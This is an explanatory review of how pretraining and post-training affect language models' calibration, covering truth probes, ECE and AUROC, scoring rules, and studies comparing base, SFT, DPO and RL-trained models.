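# How post-training changes language models' calibration and the link between what they represent and what they say

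## What are calibration, internal representation and post-training?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which gives it its command of language and most of its factual knowledge. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, or into a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Its internal representations are patterns in the numbers it computes while turning a question into an answer. Researchers can record those numbers and test what information they carry.

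Models do not always use that information when they answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave several openly available models statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and asked whether each was true or false. For the pretrained version of Apertus 1.5 8B, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers ranked every true statement above every false one. The model itself answered "False" almost every time, and its slight leanings towards "True" were usually stronger for false statements than for true ones. In a random pair of one true and one false statement, the true one drew the stronger leaning only about 27% of the time. After the first stage of post-training, the model's answers separated true statements from false ones as well as the test could measure.

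Post-training can also widen the gap between what a model represents and what it says. Laubrock asked six models, before and after post-training, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The models' internal numbers distinguished the two kinds of text well, yet the post-trained version answered less accurately than the pretrained one in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average loss was modest and the models were small by current standards (4 to 12 billion parameters), but the effect was the opposite of the one for the negated statements.

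### From predicting text to answering questions

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training then adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions of the same kind.

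Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give responses that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check, such as comparing the model's final number with the known solution to a mathematics problem. The usual reward is 1 or 0, so a confident error and a cautious but wrong guess receive the same reward, as Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM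 Forecasters Know but Don't Say*.

The Allen Institute for AI published the weights of its Olmo 3 models after each of these stages, so researchers can compare a model just before and just after a single stage and attribute a change to it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The team also released a variant trained with RLVR directly from the base model. Pretraining and post-training are not cleanly separated, however, because the team deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", which it counts as part of the base model. A base model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training begins.

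### Inside one short prompt

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "The city of New York is in the United States. This statement is:", which has about fifteen tokens, each occupying one position. A language model processes all positions through a stack of layers, and after each layer every position has its own internal state, a long list of numbers called an activation. Du and colleagues write the activation at layer *l* and position *i* as *h* with those two indices. OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, has 32 layers and about 4,000 numbers per state, so this prompt produces nearly two million numbers.

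A mechanism called attention lets each position in the prompt use information from earlier positions but not later ones. The state at "York" therefore cannot depend on the country, which comes later. The model can combine the city with the country and represent whether the claim is true only from "States" onwards. To answer, the model takes the state at the last position, the colon, after the final layer and converts it into a probability for every possible next token, including "TRUE" and "FALSE".

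A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs many statements known to be true or false through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer and position, and fits a rule that separates the two groups. Du and colleagues use a very simple rule, subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. The difference is a truth direction, and a new statement's score is how far its activation lies along that direction. Testing the probe on statements not used to fit it guards against memorization. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is available at that layer and position, not that the model uses it.

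The readout is the computation that turns represented information into an answer. In the Apertus base model, a probe at the last position perfectly recovered the truth of the negated statements, but the readout from that position combined the same numbers differently and favoured the wrong token.

### Calibration and discrimination

The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these distances in proportion to the size of the bins:

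ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The distance is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10.

Now suppose the model instead gives all 200 answers a confidence of 0.65. It gets 130 right, which is 65%, so its ECE falls to zero. But the confidence score no longer helps anyone decide which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out the same weakness: anyone who knows the overall accuracy can push ECE towards zero by giving that accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

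The constant lacks discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The constant 0.65 makes every pair a tie, so it scores 0.5. The original confidences do slightly better. Of the 9,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has higher confidence in 2,800 and the two are equal in 4,500, which gives 0.555.

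AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 would leave it at 0.555 while reducing the ECE to zero. This kind of calibration can be achieved by relabelling the confidences, and a modest set of checked answers is enough to find the right labels. Improving discrimination requires better information about the individual answers, because relabelling that keeps the order cannot improve it.

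Sarfati and colleagues found nearly this situation in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model post-trained to forecast news events. They compared the probability that the model wrote after each of 3,020 forecasts with the output of a probe on its activations. The two were about equally good at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.758 for the written probability and 0.756 for the probe. But the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the written probability. Forecasts that the model gave a probability of 0.93 came true only 70% of the time.

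ECE values from different studies are only roughly comparable, because they depend on how researchers bin the predictions. Sarfati and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Developers of large models seldom publish either kind of ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public documents for nine recent model families. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration results, which showed calibration worsening with post-training.

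### Ways of obtaining a confidence

All these measures need a confidence for each answer, and there are several ways to get one from a language model. The most direct is to use the answer probability. If a question has lettered options, the probability of the token "B" is the probability of that answer. For an answer of several tokens, one multiplies the token probabilities, often with a correction for length because each extra token lowers the product.

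This is harder when a model can word its answer freely. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking for the capital of France. A model may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one of these strings understates the probability that the model will answer Paris. They therefore sample many answers to the same question, use another language model to group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 14 of 20 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

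Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True). The model proposes an answer, then sees the question again with that answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "True". Stated confidence is simpler: the prompt asks the model to write a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure" beside its answer. One can also train a probe to predict whether the model's own answer is right, whereas the truth probe for New York was trained to predict whether a statement supplied by someone else was true.

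*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that measuring agreement requires repeated generations for every question, while a model can state its confidence in the same generation as its answer. A trained probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong to train on. Most users have only the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that people in practice rely on stated confidence, however well calibrated the probabilities behind it may be.

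These numbers measure different things, so they need not all match. Agreement reflects how consistently the model gives the same answer, and a model that has learned a popular misconception can give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. When Sarfati and colleagues raised their forecaster's temperature from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of answers in the largest group fell from 66% to 30%, while stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37%. Agreement therefore went from above the model's stated confidence to below it.

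P(True) is biased because models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible, as Kadavath and colleagues observed. This makes it harder for models to evaluate their own samples than to judge whether statements in general are true or false.

The right confidence also depends on when the model gives it, particularly for reasoning models. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence given before any reasoning from confidence given after the answer. The two can differ and both be calibrated, because the first estimates how often the model would solve the question over many attempts, while the second estimates whether the particular answer it gave is correct. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, 0.5 is the right confidence beforehand, but a much higher number may be right after an attempt in which the model checked its result by a second method.

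A model generates its stated confidence as it generates any other text, so the number depends on how the request is phrased and on what the model learned in training about how assistants express certainty. A low number may mean that the model represents the answer as doubtful, or only that the prompt led it to sound modest. Probes bypass the model's wording, but their results depend on the particular examples they were trained on. On forecasting questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the ECE of Sarfati and colleagues' probe rose from 0.044 to 0.140, still below the 0.178 for stated confidence.

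### Scoring a probability

Neither ECE nor AUROC is a sound training target on its own. A model can get a perfect ECE by reporting one suitably chosen confidence for every answer, and it can get a perfect AUROC with wildly inflated confidences if they are in the right order. A proper scoring rule avoids both problems. It is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability, so overstating and understating that probability both raise the expected penalty.

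Log loss is the most important scoring rule for language models. If the forecaster reports probability q that an answer is right, the penalty is −ln q when the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. Suppose the true chance is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611, in units called nats. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765, because the slightly smaller penalty when the answer is right doesn't make up for the much larger one when it is wrong. Reporting 0.5 gives 0.693, which is also worse than reporting the true chance.

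Some plausible penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30, so training with this penalty would encourage overconfidence. Squaring the distance fixes this and gives the Brier score, which is proper.

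For the 200 answers in the ECE example, the original confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 give a Brier score of 0.245. Using 0.65 for every answer improves the score to 0.2275, because removing the inflated 0.9 helps more than losing the original confidences' slight discrimination hurts. Changing 0.9 to 0.7 and keeping 0.6 gives the best score of the three, 0.225, because it corrects the inflation and keeps the ranking.

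Pretraining applies log loss to every token. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it penalizes misplaced confidence at each step of a base model's training. The 1-or-0 reward in RLVR depends only on whether the final answer passes the check, not on the probability that the model gave that answer.

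## Why are pretrained models often calibrated, and where does this fail?

Base models are often calibrated because misplaced confidence raises the log loss, which pretraining reduces. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 0.7 in many contexts, but the token comes next in only 60% of them. Its average loss on whether the token comes next is 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204 = 0.696 nats. Giving the token a probability of 0.6 instead would lower the loss to 0.673 nats, so training tends to remove such errors.

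This works even when the model predicts poorly. If it can't tell which of the contexts the token will follow, its loss is lowest when it gives 0.6 in all of them. If it learns to tell some of them apart, its loss falls further, so log loss improves discrimination too. Small errors add very little loss, however, because the added loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Giving 0.70 when the right figure is 0.68 adds only 0.0009 nats, compared with 0.023 in the example above. Pretraining should therefore make a model only approximately calibrated.

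### Multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice question with lettered options, one token such as "B" is the whole answer, so a model with calibrated token probabilities should give calibrated answers. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's pretrained models, which ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and several other tests, including MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. The largest model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, even on tests that were difficult for it. Calibration usually improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples.

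Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. It was worse when the model had to write out its chosen option in full instead of giving a letter, and much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely, and adding 20 solved examples to the prompt did not help. To choose "none of the above", the model has to judge whether each of the other options is right on its own, whereas with ordinary options it only has to compare them with each other.

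Kadavath and colleagues therefore asked about one proposed answer at a time, with "True" and "False" as the options. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except that it was overconfident at probabilities close to 0 or 1. So the trouble with "none of the above" may come less from an inability to judge answers separately than from how the model handles that option.

### From tokens to meanings

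When a model answers in its own words, a useful confidence estimate has to concern what the answer means. The pretraining loss does not refer to meaning, so calibrated token probabilities are not enough. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. Their next-word probabilities are naturally calibrated, yet the models mostly produce gibberish.

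Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason why calibration can still appear at this level. They group a model's sampled answers by meaning and use the largest group's share as its confidence. If the most common answer is right on only 60% of the questions where this share is 70%, the model could lower its loss on the correct answers by making every wording of its most common answer somewhat less likely on those questions.

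Nakkiran and colleagues define a family of such changes, each of which raises or lowers the probability of all wordings of the most common answer by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no change in the family would lower its loss, and close to calibrated exactly when these changes could lower its loss only slightly. The proofs hold for any model and any way of grouping answers.

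They then assume that pretraining has already found any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible predictor, because improvements that are hard to learn may remain. The assumption comes from earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues, who proved something similar for an idealized case. If small networks can represent a set of changes, those changes can't improve the slightly larger network with the lowest loss. Real training isn't guaranteed to find the lowest loss. The assumption must also hold separately for each set of questions used to test calibration, because a model could be calibrated on its training text as a whole and still be overconfident on trivia.

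The remaining step is to establish when the changes are easy to learn. Suppose a model answers "Paris" in some form 70% of the time and should do so 60% of the time. It can achieve this by multiplying the probability of every Paris answer by about 0.64 and then rescaling all the probabilities so that they sum to one. But the model writes one token at a time, so it has to distribute the change over its tokens:

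- If the answer opens with "Paris", it will certainly be a Paris answer, so this opening gets the full factor of 0.64.
- If it opens with "Rome", it will not be one, so the factor is 1.
- If it opens with "The", and 70% of the continuations lead to Paris, the factor is 1 − 0.36 × 0.7, or about 0.75.

These adjustments require the model's overall confidence before it writes anything and, at each token, the probability that the answer will end up in the most common group. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustments if these numbers were available. This shows that the adjustments are easy to represent, but not that training would find them.

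The complete argument is therefore a conjecture, with one step fully proved and the other two partially proved. It predicts that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing one, whether or not it can predict the correct answer. A model can plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?", even if the exact wording of its answer is still open, but much less plausibly for a long calculation.

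The theory covers only the confidence in the most common answer. Calibrating the whole distribution over possible answers would require a far larger family of changes, which a model could not efficiently learn. The theory also requires the questions to resemble the training text. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fails this condition, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on it. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but their models saw the possible answers before choosing.

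### Tests on base models

To test the prediction, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition-level math problems), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's earlier models).

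Every prompt contained five example questions, answered in the style the model was meant to use: a word or short phrase, a complete sentence, or, on the mathematical datasets, chain-of-thought reasoning followed by the answer. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, a variant of ECE that averages over nearby confidences instead of sorting them into bins. With their settings, it behaves much like ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

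Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were also well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, but choosing a letter tests whether a model can use a particular format, which larger models may do better. The results above use the share of sampled answers with the same meaning, which depends much less on format.

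The loss argument also helps explain why image classifiers, though trained with the same kind of loss, are often overconfident. Developers of language models watch the loss on text outside the training set and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves, even when the loss on new images is rising. On this account, calibration comes from a low loss on new data, and training with log loss is not enough to ensure it. Supervised fine-tuning also uses log loss, so a model can stay calibrated through it under this theory, but the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training.

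### When the model reasons first

Chain-of-thought reasoning made base models poorly calibrated on mathematics. For the same three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2, the calibration error rose to between 0.202 and 0.230. These models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause.

The models were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer to a question was almost always right, but often only a modest majority or plurality of the samples agreed on it. Suppose that on every problem, 30 of 50 attempts reach the correct number and the other 20 go wrong in different ways. The confidence is then always 0.6, but the accuracy of the most common answer is 100%. A confidence of 0.6 would be a good estimate of the chance that a single new attempt succeeds, but it is far too low for the answer chosen by a vote among 50 attempts.

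The theory explains why pretraining would not correct this. To raise the probability of the most common final answer, the model would have to predict that answer before writing the reasoning that leads to it. The model often can't do this, which is why reasoning is useful.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation more directly on five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They added a small set of trainable weights to each model and trained it to give the final answer immediately, with the same probabilities as the original model would after writing in its usual way. The training used only the model's own sampled answers, so it required no correct solutions. They did this for each response style on GSM8K and measured how far the trained model's distribution of answers remained from the original's.

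The models were well calibrated where they could learn to predict their own answers. They could not do this with chain-of-thought, or when the smallest model answered in full sentences, and calibration errors were large in those cases. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is 15 combinations from one model family on one dataset. Much of the pattern comes from the difference between reasoning and answering directly, which could affect calibration in other ways.

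### Judging its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues also asked whether a base model could evaluate an answer after producing it. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. The model could already rank its answers to some extent, and the examples mostly corrected the scale of its probabilities.

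Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgments on short-answer tasks. It helped less on programming and on GSM8K problems with written solutions. Answers from smaller models were easier for every model to judge, perhaps because weaker models make more obvious mistakes.

Another measure is P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model predicts before seeing any proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and calculated the fraction that were right. They then added a new output to the model and trained the whole network to predict this fraction. An untouched base model therefore doesn't produce P(IK), though the training needed only questions that the model had tried to answer.

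The main difficulty was transfer to new kinds of question. The table below shows results for the 52-billion-parameter model with P(IK) trained either on TriviaQA alone or on the first four tasks listed. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. Neither P(IK) training set included GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
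| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was good at separating the arithmetic problems the model could solve from those it could not, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On LAMBADA, the model gave low probabilities to almost everything. Its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 0.5 every time. Training on more tasks improved the ranking on GSM8K, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

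P(IK) did change appropriately when the prompt included new information. The model gave an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. It had not been trained on questions accompanied by sources.

P(IK) could still mostly measure how hard a question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, pretrained on different data, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions it got right and 0.408 on those the second got right. The second model's averages were 0.477 and 0.409. So P(IK) contained some information about the particular model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

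*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar ability on tasks without a single correct answer. Qwen3-4B-Base answered open-ended prompts and predicted how another model, GPT-5.4, would score each answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With only a few examples in the prompt, the base model's predictions agreed with GPT-5.4's scores better than random guessing would. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.702, 0.517 and 0.504 on three benchmarks.

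Zhang and colleagues then alternated reinforcement learning with training on the judge's actual scores. Agreement rose to 0.746, 0.609 and 0.609 with only 160 different examples. They argue that so little training could only bring out an ability that pretraining had already produced. The small number of examples supports this, but the initial result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can agree fairly well with the judge, and beat random guesses, by guessing near the judge's usual score. Their measure of "calibration" is agreement with a judge that may be wrong, so it is not comparable with ECE and does not show how often the answers are true.

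### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

A perfectly calibrated model can still often say false things. If it has no information about a person's birthday, it may give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong, and a reader can't tell from the sentence "She was born on 3 March" that the model gave that date a low probability. A base model is also unlikely to admit ignorance instead, because such admissions seldom interrupt the text it was trained on.

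Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must generate such falsehoods at a certain rate. They consider a simplified world in which each training document states at most one fact, every stated fact is true, and the model generates text without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, such as what someone ate for lunch, where and why, so no rule would let a model work out those it has not seen. The model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that frequency in natural text.

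The argument starts with the facts missing from the training data. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 such documents, and 500 of them each state a fact that appears in no other document. About half of future documents will then state facts the model has never seen, according to the Good–Turing estimate, a classic statistical result.

If the model only repeated facts from training, everything it said would be true. But it would produce those facts about twice as often as they occur in natural text, so it would not be calibrated. To be calibrated, it must give about half its probability to statements it has not seen. Nothing in the training data shows which of these are true, and the plausible false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. So nearly all of that half will be false. In general, with high probability over the choice of training data:

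Rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as false statements increasingly outnumber true ones. The bound also requires that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) examines such assumptions and notes that a weaker version of the theorem has an error term that grows with the training corpus, so the theorem guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough. A further regularity assumption removes this dependence on corpus size.

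The theorem applies to fewer falsehoods than the paper's title suggests. It does not explain why a model would invent the titles of well-known articles, which usually appear many times in the training data, or make mistakes in arithmetic, where it can learn the rule. These errors need other explanations, such as a network too small to store everything or false statements in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to models that respond to prompts, and argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if all the training data were correct. It also reports asking three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

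Calibration also depends on what counts as the right answer. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people write, and Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not distinguish the truth from what humans say. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model that predicts their writing well will give the misconception a high probability.

Kalai and Vempala note that a model can avoid falsehoods by giving up some calibration, for example by keeping to facts it has seen often. It can also look up rare facts in a database. They suggest that post-training gives up calibration to reduce falsehoods, and cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse. However, those results come from a multiple-choice exam, whereas the theorem concerns the frequency of statements in freely generated text. The results show that post-training can reduce calibration,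 but not that it does so in exchange for fewer falsehoods.

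## How does each kind of post-training change calibration?

The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Both plots use the same subset of MMLU to compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D with how often those options were right. OpenAI reported an ECE of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model. On average, the probabilities were off by less than one percentage point before PPO and by about seven afterward.

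Post-training does not seem to have made GPT-4 less accurate. On a separate set of exams, the base and post-trained models did equally well on multiple-choice questions on average. But the calibration plots show the model only before and after post-training, and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its training method, so we can't tell the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any earlier stage.

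No comparable before-and-after test has turned up in developers' more recent documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in a review that covered GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, among others, though they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Most later evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working on smaller models with published weights.

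Comparing unrelated models can't isolate the effect of post-training, because they differ in too many other ways. On US medical licensing questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability. That difference is much larger than the one between the two versions of GPT-4, but it could come from model size, pretraining data or post-training.

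### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with two versions of it, one trained with SFT and one trained with SFT and then DPO. They measured confidence the same way as in their tests of base models. When the models answered in full sentences, the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This agrees with their theory, since SFT uses log loss and DPO does not.

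SFT can still worsen calibration. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 on TriviaQA after each post-training stage and found it worse calibrated than the base model every time. They measured confidence differently, as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. In "The capital of France is Paris", most tokens are easy to predict whichever city the model names, so this average can be high even when the model is unsure of the city.

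Wordy answers are probably not the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues also had each base model score the answers its post-trained version had written. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.031 with the Llama 3.1 8B base model's probabilities and 0.173 with the post-trained model's. The figures were 0.112 and 0.341 for Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.027 and 0.212 for OLMo 2 7B. The answers were the same in each pair, so the difference must come from the probabilities. Style may still account for part of it, because a base model probably assigns a lower probability to an assistant's phrasing than the assistant does.

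The loss argument is consistent with such damage, because an SFT dataset is far smaller and narrower than a pretraining corpus. A model may become calibrated for the kind of exchange in the SFT dataset and lose calibration on trivia. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier work that attributes the damage to overlap between the two datasets. If the model already knows the facts in its fine-tuning examples, further training on them can raise its confidence without making it more accurate.

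Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested three models that answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. Higher confidence doesn't worsen calibration if accuracy rises by the same amount.

### Three kinds of training on the same data

In the Mistral comparison, DPO came after SFT and used different data. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, instead trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data for 1,600 steps each: one with SFT, one with DPO and one with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

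They tested the models on seven tasks. For the four classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. For mathematics and trivia, it was a form of P(True) in which the model judged its own answer with "Yes" or "No". The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
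| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT greatly improved both calibration and discrimination. Reinforcement learning (GRPO) and DPO both lowered the ECE somewhat in this experiment, although Xie and colleagues conclude that these methods cause overconfidence. Only DPO reduced AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without any change in confidence. But this can't be the full explanation, because on TriviaQA without supporting documents, the ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and 0.172 with DPO, while accuracy hardly changed with GRPO (from 54.2% to 54.4%) and fell slightly with DPO (to 53.3%).

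Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows how further training affects a model that is already overconfident. Because the experiment does not include the base model, it can't show how much of the original miscalibration came from reinforcement learning.

TriviaQA shows most clearly what SFT restored. Before SFT, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 25% of its answers a confidence below 0.1 and about 69% a confidence of at least 0.9, with very few in between. Only 54% of its answers were right, so at least a fifth of the high-confidence answers must have been wrong. After SFT, about 82% of the answers had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9. An application that looks up documents when confidence falls below a threshold could then control how often it does so by adjusting the threshold.

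This training differed from ordinary SFT because its data, which covered all seven tasks, included examples in which the model judged its own answers. Log loss on these judgments directly rewards calibrated probabilities for "Yes" and "No", whereas imitating a typical assistant's responses does not. For the mathematics and trivia answers, Xie and colleagues used the model's own correct responses as examples, which protected its accuracy. When they trained on the original GSM8K solutions instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

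### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and its confidence can be informative at one point and misleading at another. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant model, and three versions of it that they trained on the same collection of mathematics problems:

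- The SFT version imitated correct solutions written by a larger teacher model.
- The RL version trained with GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer.
- The third version used on-policy distillation (OPD), in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

They measure confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities are, averaging −ln p over the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.69, while tokens at 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, because the unlikely second token has a large negative logarithm. This average is not a probability, so ECE can't be computed for it. The experiment instead measures how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, and whether using it improves accuracy.

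Li and colleagues tested whether the model's confidence before reasoning separated the problems that a majority vote of its answers would get right from the others. While the model reasoned, they stopped solutions whose recent confidence fell too low and excluded them from the final result. After it finished, they compared a majority vote over all solutions with a vote among the most confident 10%. The early-stopping figures are from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the others are averages over four tests.

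| Model | Before: AUROC | During: accuracy with all tokens → 30% of tokens | After: vote among all | After: vote among top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | – | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| OPD | 0.644 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the RL model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail to solve, so its confidence predicted success worse than chance on all four tests. An AUROC of 0.320 still reflects some information, since reversing the ranking would give 0.680. But this confidence comes only from the probabilities for the first token of the solution, which may depend more on how the model tends to begin than on whether it can solve the problem.

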